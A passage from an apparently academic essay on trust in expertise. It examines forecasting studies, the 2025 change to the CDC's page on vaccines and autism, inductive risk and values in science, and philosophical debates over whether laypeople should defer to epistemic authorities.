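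Kahneman and Klein cited a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts performed poorly. A person can also be skilled at one part of a job but not another. An auditor may be good at checking accounts but bad at noticing signs of fraud, because auditors get no feedback on frauds that go undetected.

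Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Seeing his predictions come true would have made him more confident every year.

Everyday experience of vaccines and autism meets neither condition well. A paediatrician vaccinates nearly all her patients, so she has few unvaccinated children to compare them with, and a diagnosis may come years after the injection. Parents often notice the first signs of autism in a child's second year, around the time of the first MMR dose, and they would see the same sequence whether or not the vaccine contributed. Through no fault of their own, neither the paediatrician nor the parents can offer good evidence from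 experience about what causes autism.

However, the two conditions apply only to intuition, and an epidemiologist who compares vaccinated and unvaccinated children isn't relying on intuition. The comparison provides the feedback that clinical experience lacks. A field can therefore have experts on a question even if nobody's intuitions about it are very reliable.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expertise in a field with poor feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them between the mid-1980s and 2003. A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a country's growth could speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Someone who knew nothing could give each answer a probability of one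 third, and Tetlock used this strategy as one of his benchmarks.

The experts were badly overconfident. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not. They did no better in their own specialities than well-read people from other fields, and simple statistical rules that extrapolated from past trends beat them. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Tetlock and Dan Gardner later explained in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts beat guessing most easily on questions about the next year, and that their accuracy fell towards the level of guessing on questions about three to five years ahead.

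Tetlock's study is strong evidence against trusting confident long-range political forecasts, but weak evidence that ordinary people would do better. It doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though people often cite it that way. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in *Have the Experts Been Weighed, Measured, and Found Wanting?* (2007) that Tetlock had deliberately avoided questions that specialists would find too easy. A test made up of hard questions can't show how much experts know about their field as a whole. The well-read outsiders in the study were also specialists of some kind. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts when Tetlock gave them a similar task.

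A later test gave similar results. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked teams of social scientists to forecast trends such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias in the United States, month by month for a year. Eighty-six teams took part in the first round and 120 in the second. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. But teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data.

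These results apply more to the immigration dispute than to the vaccine dispute. A forecast of how the next decade of immigration will change support for the welfare state closely resembles the questions Tetlock's experts got wrong, so confidence in it should stay close to what past trends alone would suggest. Whether a vaccine given to hundreds of thousands of children raised their rate of autism is a question about the past, and there are records of what happened to each child.

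### Being an authority and being in authority

Political philosophers distinguish being *an* authority on a subject from being *in* authority. A football referee is in authority, so if she awards a goal, it counts even if the ball never crossed the line. A retired striker watching from the stands may be an authority on the game and see the mistake, but he can't change the score.

People can have good reason to comply with a referee or other official who is wrong, because a match or a legal system wouldn't work if everyone followed only the decisions they agreed with. But this gives them no reason to believe the official is right. An official's word supports a factual claim only if the official, or whoever advises her, is likely to get such claims right.

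Expertise and official authority often go together. Governments appoint specialists to run health agencies, so people reasonably get used to treating an agency's announcements as the opinion of its scientists. The agency's website is then useful because competent people supply the answers. If they stop doing so, the agency still keeps its name, logo and official authority, and the public might go on trusting it as before.

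### The CDC's autism page

This arguably happened at the CDC in November 2025. Until then, the agency's page on autism and vaccines said that studies had found no link between the two, as Koda reported for CNN. A copy of the page dated 30 December 2024 also said that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients" and autism.

On 19 November officials replaced this with a page on which they called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". They added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, and that the CDC had made its earlier statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". They kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk and a footnote explaining that it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a physician, had backed Robert F. Kennedy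 Jr.'s nomination as health secretary only after Kennedy promised, among other things, not to remove such statements.

Swenson (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Kennedy told the New York Times he had personally directed the change. Such a step is highly unusual for a health secretary, according to the Times report summarised in KFF Health News' *RFK Jr. Personally Told CDC To Change Website On Vaccines And Autism* (2025). Former CDC leaders and current officials said the agency's career staff had not been involved in the change or even known about it, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*.

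The officials' best argument concerned vaccines given before a baby's first birthday. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion. The older blanket statement therefore covered some vaccines for which the direct evidence was more limited than for MMR. According to Reuters, Kennedy accepted in the interview that large studies of MMR and of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, had found no link, but said there were gaps elsewhere.

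Specialists replied that researchers had tested the proposed reasons why infant vaccines might cause autism, even if they hadn't tested every vaccine separately. They had studied thimerosal, the number of proteins and sugars in the vaccines, and aluminium, which manufacturers add to several infant vaccines to strengthen the immune response. Anders Hviid, who led the Danish MMR study, had co-authored a 2025 study of more than 1.2 million Danish children that found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. He told FactCheck.org that the new page reversed the burden of proof. Daniel Salmon, a vaccine-safety specialist whom the Times had quoted, wrote in *Dr. Salmon provides clarity and context for his quotes* that he did not support the changes. He counted at least 16 rigorous studies of MMR, thimerosal and multiple vaccines, including those against diphtheria, whooping cough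 and tetanus, and none had found a link with autism.

Professional bodies sided with these specialists. The American Academy of Pediatrics said the evidence clearly showed no link. A WHO committee reaffirmed this eight days after the change. It had considered the question several times between 2002 and 2012 and rejected a causal link each time, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025).

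The officials' use of the aluminium study is harder to defend than their point about gaps. They cited a supplementary figure showing a 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome per extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The journal's editor noted that the secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 27 of these would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The officials also dismissed the MMR studies partly because they were observational, yet presented a correlation between aluminium and autism rates over time as a reason for concern. That correlation is also observational, and it is much weaker evidence because it compares national trends without checking whether the children who received more aluminium were the ones who developed autism.

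The change itself gave a parent almost no reason to revise her credence that vaccines cause autism. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years and would probably have ordered it whether or not they cause autism, so its likelihood ratio, in the terms of Bayes' rule, was close to 1. A new study could have given her a reason, but then the study, not the change, would have been the evidence. She could only work out how little the change showed if she knew who had written the page. On Worsnip's compromise, the reports that the agency's own scientists had no part in the change are a strong enough reason to defeat the usual presumption in favour of a recognised source.

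Officials changed the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then said he would support the nominee for CDC director. But according to Funk (2026) in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, the updated version still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based. In August, Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer felt able to send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some wrote their own. In September, Kennedy again questioned vaccine safety in a speech to an anti-vaccine group, and his department was still working to reshape federal vaccine policy, according to Owens (2026) in *RFK Jr. questions vaccine safety at anti-vaccine organization gathering*.

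### How much proof is enough

In claiming that their predecessors had spoken "to prevent vaccine hesitancy", the officials accused them of letting values shape a scientific statement. Many philosophers of science think values have to shape such statements to some extent.

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that scientists must make value judgements in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly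 accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

A simple rule makes the argument precise. Let *p* be the credence in a claim, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose our credence in a claim is 0.6. If wrongly accepting the claim does 1 unit of harm and wrongly rejecting it does 9, the threshold for acceptance is 0.1, so we should accept it. If we swap the harms, the threshold is 0.9 and we should reject it. Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken about the facts.

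If "undecided" is also an option, choosing it does some harm too, such as through delay. Suppose accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one does 10 units of harm, and staying undecided does 2. Then it is best to accept the claim if your credence in it is above 0.8, reject it if your credence is below 0.2, and stay undecided in between.

In terms of odds, which are sometimes easier to use, the rule is to accept a claim when its odds are greater than *A* / *R*. After the imaginary study in the previous section, Ben's odds that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism were 400:1. He should refuse to accept this claim only if he thinks that falsely reassuring parents would be more than 400 times as bad as falsely alarming them. For Ana, whose odds were 25:1, it would have to be more than 25 times as bad. Since a false alarm can lead to deaths from measles, even a ratio of 25 would be hard to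 defend.

The harm a mistake would do affects only how confident we should be before acting on a claim. It doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true, and it can't make a weak study count for more than a strong one. A health secretary may say he wants more proof of safety than his predecessors did, but this wouldn't justify citing a correlation between national trends while dismissing studies that followed individual children.

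Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people combine these with their own values. Jeffrey's example was whether a batch of polio vaccine was free from active virus. Someone giving it to children would need to be much surer of this than someone giving it to animals, so a scientist could serve both by reporting a probability but not by simply "accepting" the hypothesis.

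Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it, just as being fairly hungry is different from concluding that one is. That distinction seems right, but scientists also have to calculate and publish their probabilities, and they make many decisions in doing so.

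Heather Douglas based her reply on these decisions. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and pathologists looked for tumours in slides of the rats' livers. Pathologists examined the same slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. They had to decide whether to count borderline slides as cancerous. Counting them risks overstating dioxin's danger and burdening industry needlessly, while leaving them out risks leaving people exposed. The final probability already reflects such choices, so reporting it doesn't leave all the value judgements to the user.

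In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help to determine how much evidence is enough, but may not serve as evidence themselves. On this view, CDC scientists would have been wrong to assert that vaccines don't cause autism merely because saying so would keep vaccination rates up. But wanting to prevent measles doesn't weaken the evidence, and even the revised page acknowledged that reviewers had found strong evidence of no association between the MMR vaccine and autism.

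Gregor Betz defended a position close to Jeffrey's in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by hedging their conclusions until they are beyond reasonable doubt. For example, they can report a range instead of a single figure, or say what follows under each of several assumptions. A pathologist could report how many slides were borderline. But a sufficiently cautious conclusion may be too vague to use, and deciding when a doubt is reasonable still requires a threshold, though perhaps one that people with very different values could share.

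How much this matters depends on how much the choices affect the result, which researchers can check. Other reasonable methods barely changed Hviid and colleagues' result for MMR, so a researcher who feared one error much more than the other would have reported nearly the same thing. In the immigration project, different choices produced significant results in both directions. Jeffrey's advice works well for the MMR study, but for the immigration project a single probability from one team would hide most of what a reader needs to know. Publishing the results under many different choices would be better.

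### Who may set the costs

Specialists are often the first people asked how cautious society should be, but their training doesn't qualify them to answer. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about people competent in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or skills. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for many diseases, is one of the best-known examples.

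Experts can do serious harm when they make claims outside their field. In 1999 Sally Clark was tried in England for murdering her two sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. The figure came from multiplying 1/8,543, an estimate for a single death, by itself. This is correct only if the deaths are independent, and they may not be, because siblings share genes and a home. Meadow was a recognised expert on child abuse, but the calculation was a statistical one, and the Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to it in 2001. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results.

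Trespassers can sometimes defend themselves by showing that their skills transfer, as when a statistician finds an error in a medical paper. Many important questions also belong to several fields at once, so nobody could answer them without trespassing. Ballantyne accepts that some trespassing is justified, but he thinks people who notice they are trespassing should usually become less confident, and that specialists from different fields should work together on shared questions.

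Worsnip applies the idea to values. An epidemiologist may know how a virus spreads without having any special expertise in weighing infections against loneliness or lost schooling. Even if moral experts exist, they needn't be the scientific experts. He adds that specialists who seem to preach about values risk making people distrust them about facts too. Doctors who have treated measles may know better than most people how bad it is, but this is mostly factual knowledge that they can pass on, just as parents of autistic children can explain that many people exaggerate how bad autism is. This knowledge doesn't give either group the right to decide for everyone else how to weigh measles against autism.

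In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls the inference from "she knows best" to "she should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. The natural response is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Democracies do often put experts in charge, for instance in central banks. Their expertise is a reason to appoint them, but their authority comes from the appointment, which is made under laws that elected representatives passed and can repeal.

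Some objections apply even when experts only advise and citizens choose to believe them. Han van Wietmarschen, whose argument Worsnip summarises, thinks political deference can conflict with two democratic ideals. Citizens should base political decisions on considerations they can justify to one another, and they should have an equal opportunity to influence the outcome. If I support a policy only because an economist does, I may be unable to justify it to you, and the economist in effect gains influence over my vote.

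One reply is to distinguish deferring about facts from deferring about values. A citizen can justify relying on epidemiologists by pointing to their methods and results, which others can question, and she still decides for herself how much risk is acceptable. Thomas Christiano defends this kind of division of labour, in which citizens choose society's aims and specialists work out how to achieve them. Douglas's argument shows that the division can't be perfectly clean, but specialists can make it cleaner by explaining which of their choices affected the result and by including colleagues with different politics, who are likely to notice choices they missed.

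Another objection is that telling people to defer to experts often means telling disadvantaged people to defer to privileged ones, because expertise usually requires education, and access to education is unequal across race and class. Worsnip notes one reply, that disadvantaged people may be the experts on their own oppression, in which case the privileged should defer to them. He grants that this doesn't cover the many subjects that require formal training. For those subjects, unequal education is a strong reason to widen access to the professions and to listen when people report that researchers have ignored their problems. It is a weaker reason for anyone to reject a well-tested medical claim now, since doing so wouldn't make the profession fairer and might harm their children.

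Worsnip also describes a totalitarian state that has convinced its citizens that everything it does is wise and just. They could vote freely and sincerely, but their votes wouldn't express values of their own, and a society in which everyone automatically defers to experts might have the same fault. The comparison is a good reason to oppose automatic deference about values, but it is less convincing about facts if specialists are free to contradict one another and the public is free to criticise them, because citizens can then discover that their trust was misplaced. The reaction to the CDC's page depended on both freedoms.

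The people who will bear the consequences of a decision, or representatives who answer to them, should therefore decide how to weigh those consequences. If a decision affects only one person, such as whether to accept the side effects of a painkiller, that person can choose the threshold. Vaccination is harder, because parents decide for children who can't choose, and an unvaccinated child can infect a baby who is too young for the vaccine. No parent has the right to weigh these risks for other people's children, so a legislature, or an agency acting under its laws, has a legitimate role in deciding what schools may require.

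That role doesn't extend to estimating the probabilities. Kennedy holds an office created by law, and the Senate confirmed him, so he has a better claim than Hviid to say how cautious US health policy should be. He could have told parents openly that he wanted stronger evidence about infant vaccines than his predecessors had asked for, said how much stronger, and explained why this was worth the risk of more measles and whooping cough. Parents and senators could then have argued with him about that trade-off, while leaving the job of estimating the risk to people who know how to do it.

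## Should laypeople set their own judgement aside?

A mother who accepts that epidemiologists know more than she does about vaccines may still have her own reasons for doubt. Perhaps she has read a few studies, and her neighbour's son stopped talking soon after his MMR injection. Most philosophers who write about deference think she should give the epidemiologists' opinion a lot of weight, but they disagree about what she should do with her own reasons. On the total evidence view, she should weigh them together with the experts' opinion, even if they count for much less. On the preemption view, she should stop using them to decide what to believe, because the experts' opinion replaces them.

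### Raz, Zagzebski and preemptive reasons

Preemption began as an idea about political authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. The arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides before she decides. If the two people then weighed her decision against those same reasons, they would count the reasons twice, and they might as well not have asked her. Raz concluded that an authority's directive is a preemptive reason, one that replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. For example, a driver who treats the traffic law as authoritative stops at a red light without weighing how late she is against the size of the fine.

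Linda Zagzebski applied this account to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Four of her theses are modelled on Raz's:

- Content-independence: my reason to adopt an authority's belief doesn't depend on what the belief is. If she had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe that.
- Preemption: the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it.
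- Dependence: the authority should have formed her belief in a way that I would conscientiously judge worth copying.
- Justification: I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. In a second version, the test is whether the belief is more likely to survive my own later reflection.

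Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that deference follows from autonomy, because a person who governs her own beliefs and wants them to be true will rely on people who are better placed to find the truth. Many people, by contrast, think that deferring means giving up one's autonomy.

A government can create a duty to drive on the left just by announcing it, even if nobody had a reason to do so before. An epistemic authority has no such power, as Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, and this is an important limit on the parallel with politics. If an astronomer has no good evidence that a comet is coming, her saying so gives other people only a misleading reason to expect one.

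### Huemer's case against thinking for yourself

Huemer (2005) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* by comparing three ways to approach a public controversy. With "credulity", you find out what most experts believe and believe it too. With "skepticism", you suspend judgement straight away. With "critical thinking", which textbooks usually recommend, you assess the arguments and evidence on their merits and give no weight to the fact that an expert accepts a conclusion. But nobody would tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself, and Huemer doubts that public controversies are different.

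Suppose the experts agree. If you think the matter through and reach their conclusion, you have gained nothing over believing them. If you reach a different one, you are probably wrong. If you can't decide, you have probably missed a truth you could have learned from them. Now suppose the experts are divided. If you can't decide either, you could have suspended judgement at the start. If you do reach a conclusion, you have little reason to trust it, since people with more knowledge and time have studied the question without reaching agreement.

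Huemer also describes an undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course, studied a hard question in moral philosophy and reached a conclusion. His professor, who hasn't studied the question, wouldn't adopt the conclusion on his word. If she doesn't think his method is reliable enough for her to use his conclusion, it seems odd to advise him to rely on it.

Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, replies that credulity takes critical thinking too. There is often no poll of the experts, so a layperson has to work out who they are and what most of them believe. This is right, but Huemer's main target is the layperson who assesses the data and arguments herself, not the one who assesses the experts. A more serious problem is that the critical thinker Huemer describes ignores expert opinion altogether, which few sensible people do. Huemer considers the compromise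 of weighing the experts' views along with your own, but answers that your own impression should count for less than a typical expert's, so it would hardly affect the result once you had consulted many experts. Since people tend to overrate their own impressions, trying to include yours would probably do more harm than good.

Someone could also object that Huemer's advice undermines itself, because most philosophers recommend critical thinking and a reader who defers to experts should believe them. He replies that he is addressing the philosophers, who have to assess his argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them about it.

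He allows one important exception. If experts haven't seriously tried to assess the evidence, perhaps because they are biased, a layperson who does try might do better. But she needs evidence that people like her are less biased than the experts, not just that experts can be biased.

### The track-record argument

Raz's best-known argument for preemption is about error rates. Suppose I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, but I still make up my own mind first and then give her opinion some extra weight. My error rate falls to hers in the cases where this changes my mind, but it stays the same where I keep my own opinion, so I can do as well as she does only if I defer every time.

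Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, you are right on 70%, and your errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, you will both be right on 63 and both be wrong on 3. Only the expert will be right on 27, and only you will be right on 7. You will therefore disagree on 34 questions, and the expert will be right on 27 of those, or about 79%.

| Policy | Questions right out of 100 |
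|---|---|
| Always trust yourself | 70 |
| Override the expert in half of your disagreements, at random | 80 |
| Always defer | 90 |

Overriding the expert raises your score only if you can pick out disagreements in which she is probably wrong. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey thinks people can do this. She suggests following an authority unless the claim is highly doubtful or you are certain that the authority is wrong. Suppose you feel certain that the expert is wrong in 4 of the 34 disagreements. If you are right in 3 of those 4, you score 92. If you are right in only 1, you score 88, which is worse than if you had deferred.

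The dispute depends partly on how often people are right when they feel certain. Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, thinks certainty is a poor guide to the truth for laypeople, and cites the psychologist David Dunning's work on how people judge their own competence. People feel sure of an answer when they can give reasons for it, when it comes to them easily, or when it fits what they already believe. All of these can be true of someone who knows very little. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for instance, a car is hidden behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another that doesn't hide it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but most people are confident that there is no point in switching, and in the studies Grundmann cites, about 85% didn't switch. He accepts that whether Lackey's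 policies work is an empirical question. They seem unlikely to work for technical questions, where laypeople often feel certain because of what they haven't learnt.

Lackey's better objection is that you can always follow the expert without ignoring your own reasons. You could keep them but treat the expert's opinion as strong enough to outweigh them every time. Zagzebski had cited experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject must predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time. The rats have the better policy, but this doesn't show that anyone should disregard evidence about red.

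Grundmann replies that it would be arbitrary to give the expert's opinion whatever weight is needed for it to prevail, and that a reasonable weight will sometimes be too small for that. Suppose a layperson has a credence of 0.1 in a claim, the expert has a credence of 0.55, and the layperson thinks the expert is twice as trustworthy as herself. The weighted average is 0.4, so the layperson will think the claim is probably false although the expert thinks it is probably true. This result depends on averaging, which is only one way to combine opinions.

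The argument also leaves out the fact that, in its own example, the expert is more likely to be right when you agree with her. When you agree, you are both right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95%. When you disagree, she is right in only 79%. If you ignore your own opinion, you will have a credence of 0.9 in her answer every time. Your yes-or-no verdicts will be as good as anyone's, but you will be slightly underconfident when you agree with her and overconfident when you don't. This can matter when mistakes are serious. If wrongly accepting a claim is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is about 0.83, so you should accept the expert's claim when you agree with it and not when you don't. But this advantage depends on your errors being independent of the expert's. If she has already taken into account everything you would think of, your opinion may add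 nothing to hers.

### Higher-order defeat

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann tried to explain why a layperson's reasons would add nothing. They relied on the idea of a defeater, which is information that takes away someone's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater means that the evidence no longer supports the original one. For example, someone looking at widgets that appear red has good reason to think they are red, until a colleague tells her that red light is shining on them. Their appearance is then no longer good evidence that they are red, though she hasn't learnt that they are some other colour.

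Higher-order defeat occurs when the information is about the person's own reasoning. In Grundmann's example, someone has a perfect proof of a mathematical result and then learns from a trustworthy source that she has been breathing a gas that makes invalid proofs seem valid. The proof is correct, but she can no longer rationally rely on it.

Constantin and Grundmann argue that it is irrational for a layperson to give her own evidence any weight once she has an expert's opinion. Hexsel sets out their reasoning in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. The layperson has good reason to think that the expert has considered the relevant evidence and assessed it better than she could. If she gives her own evidence even a little weight, her degree of belief will differ from the expert's, and she will have reason to think it less accurate.

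Critics sometimes miss the limits of this account. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann says that preemption does not apply if the layperson has reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. Even when it does apply, it affects only reasons within the expert's field. The layperson can still use what she knows about his credentials, honesty and logic, and about what his colleagues think. *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann 2026) develops the theory at book length and answers ten common challenges to it.

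The argument shows that a layperson's reasoning should often count for very little, but not that it should always count for nothing. Grundmann imagines asking Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, to add 175,998 and 22,453. Bryan answers 198,451. Grundmann says you shouldn't use your own calculation, because if your answer differed from Bryan's, the mistake would probably be yours, and if it matched, it would make no difference. But a matching answer should make you more confident, because two people who add separately rarely get the same wrong six-digit answer.

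In reply to a similar objection, Grundmann argues that relying on the expert is still safer, because a layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. That is a good reason to trust Bryan more than yourself, but it doesn't follow that your calculation is worthless. The gas ruins the mathematician's ability to recognise a valid proof, whereas Bryan's skill shows only that you are worse at arithmetic than he is. Grundmann accepts that defeat can be partial when the evidence of someone's expertise is weak. It seems defeat can also be partial when that evidence is strong, if the layperson has some competence of her own. A physicist who reads a vaccine study, for example, might notice a real statistical error. But preemption is a very good approximation for a reader who doesn't know what a confidence interval is.

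### Absurd claims and predatory experts

Zagzebski imagined a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, which is more than one a second. Obviously the patient should refuse. Lackey argues that the preemption view can't explain why, because the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, and on that view the doctor's word replaces that knowledge. Zagzebski's answer is that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But if she does so because his advice conflicts with her own medical beliefs, she is weighing those beliefs against his word, as she should on the total evidence view.

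Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, and argues instead that the patient can use reasons from outside medicine. If doctors ever prescribed so many pills, she would probably have heard of it, so this doctor is probably at odds with his colleagues. Similarly, a viewer can use physics to object to a forecast that it will rain potatoes. Grundmann considers eight absurd claims and finds that laypeople can reject six of them this way. The other two are the pills and a pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men, if the listener lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other experts think. He accepts that it would then be rational to believe the doctor and the pastor, because rational beliefs can be false. He adds that a patient might still reasonably want a second opinion before acting on such advice.

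This handles most realistic cases, since few people in a public dispute are cut off from every other expert. It also explains why laypeople can't reject an expert's claim just because it seems absurd, since relativity theory seems absurd to most people at first. But the isolated patient remains a serious problem for the view. She has swallowed food and medicine all her life, and it is hard to believe that one doctor's word makes all this experience irrelevant. If we say instead that her experience is everyday knowledge and not part of medicine, she can reject the advice, but then much of what laypeople know about health will be exempt from preemption too. The total evidence view gives a simpler explanation, which is that the doctor's opinion is strong evidence but the patient's evidence against this advice is stronger.

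Lackey later raised the problem of predatory experts. One of her examples, as Hexsel reports it, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical authority to sexually assault thousands of patients over thirty years. Suppose a patient is alarmed by what such a doctor is doing, and he assures her that it is standard practice. Lackey argues that the preemption view would require the patient to believe him and disregard her own alarm, because what counts as standard practice is a question within his field.

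Hexsel defends a narrower version of Constantin and Grundmann's view against this objection. His first reply is that it applies only when a layperson finds out what an expert really believes, and this doctor is lying. That doesn't help much, because the patient can't tell whether he is lying. Hexsel's second reply is better. If the doctor's behaviour was suspicious before he explained it, the patient has reason to doubt his sincerity, so his word never gains the authority to replace her own reasons. Grundmann's distinction gives the same result, since signs of dishonesty aren't medical evidence.

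This reply works when the patient can recognise the behaviour as suspicious without medical knowledge, but less well when her suspicion depends on a sense of what doctors normally do, because the doctor claims to know that better than she does. A patient who had learnt always to set such feelings aside would be easier to deceive. She doesn't need to be confident that something is wrong before she stops the examination or asks for another member of staff, because wrongly trusting the doctor would be much worse than wrongly doubting him.

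### Reasons the expert hasn't considered

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, questions the assumption that an expert has already considered everything a layperson has. Jäger's example is the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. He calculated carefully and chose a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. The instructor apparently didn't know Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

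Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that someone who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't base the belief on them is no longer justified in holding it. She thinks we should base our beliefs on our own good reasons as well as on the authority's word. As Jäger explains, she also argues from probability. If an authority believes a claim, and you have a separate reason for it that neither depends on the authority's opinion nor weakens it, the claim is more probable given both than given the authority's opinion alone. Setting your reason aside would therefore discard some of the support for the claim.

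Defenders of preemption often reply that a layperson who weighs her own reason alongside an authority's opinion counts that reason twice, because the opinion already reflects it. This reply is fair only if the authority has considered the reason. Constantin and Grundmann accept this, since on their view evidence loses its force only if the layperson has no reason to think the expert ignored it. They also discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing can weigh this against the prediction, because her method of checking is as good as the astronomer's. They say that the question has then left the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that, by the same reasoning, the astronomer would lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet, and it would be strange for her to lose it when her prediction was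 correct.

The reply successfully defends the view but makes it much less ambitious. The Cumbrian farmers who knew how hill sheep behave when fenced in had evidence that the government's scientists hadn't considered, so neither view would have required them to disregard it.

Grundmann thinks experts need to have considered only the type of evidence a person has, not that person's own evidence, and this matters for vaccines. Suppose a neighbour's son stopped talking after his MMR injection. No epidemiologist has examined him, but researchers know that many parents have noticed signs of autism soon after vaccination, and they designed their studies partly to find out whether this happens more often than it would by chance. The evidence they have assessed therefore already includes, in effect, his mother's observation. It would not include an unusual reaction that nobody had studied.

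### What deference does to understanding

Jäger also objects that experts can give us more than true beliefs. A good teacher wants her pupils to see which of their own reasons were good, which were bad and how they fit together, rather than drop those reasons and adopt her conclusions. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), in which Jäger first made this argument, calls this "Socratic" authority. Socrates claimed to know very little, but people understood a question better after talking to him. Jäger also doubts that people can keep in mind reasons they think are good while making no use of them.

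Lackey fears a worse outcome, in which someone who has always deferred to an authority discovers that the authority is a fraud. She will have almost no evidence or practice in reasoning with which to form her own view, because she never needed either.

Grundmann replies that she could usually turn to other experts. He agrees that understanding matters, and thinks a layperson can pursue it without basing her beliefs on her own reasoning. An amateur mathematician can believe a theorem because mathematicians have proved it, and also try to prove it himself "off-line", as an exercise. If he succeeds, he understands why the theorem is true. He can also judge his progress by checking how often his attempts match what the experts say.

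This reply is convincing, and medical students learn in a similar way, by making a diagnosis and then comparing it with the consultant's. A parent could likewise read the Danish study to understand how researchers test for a link, without treating her reading as a test of whether they were right. The reply also shows that the preemption view doesn't require people to stop thinking. But it leaves one case unexplained. If the amateur repeatedly finds what looks like a flaw in a published proof, and nobody can explain to him why it isn't one, he eventually has some reason to think the proof is wrong, and his off-line reasoning seems to have become evidence.

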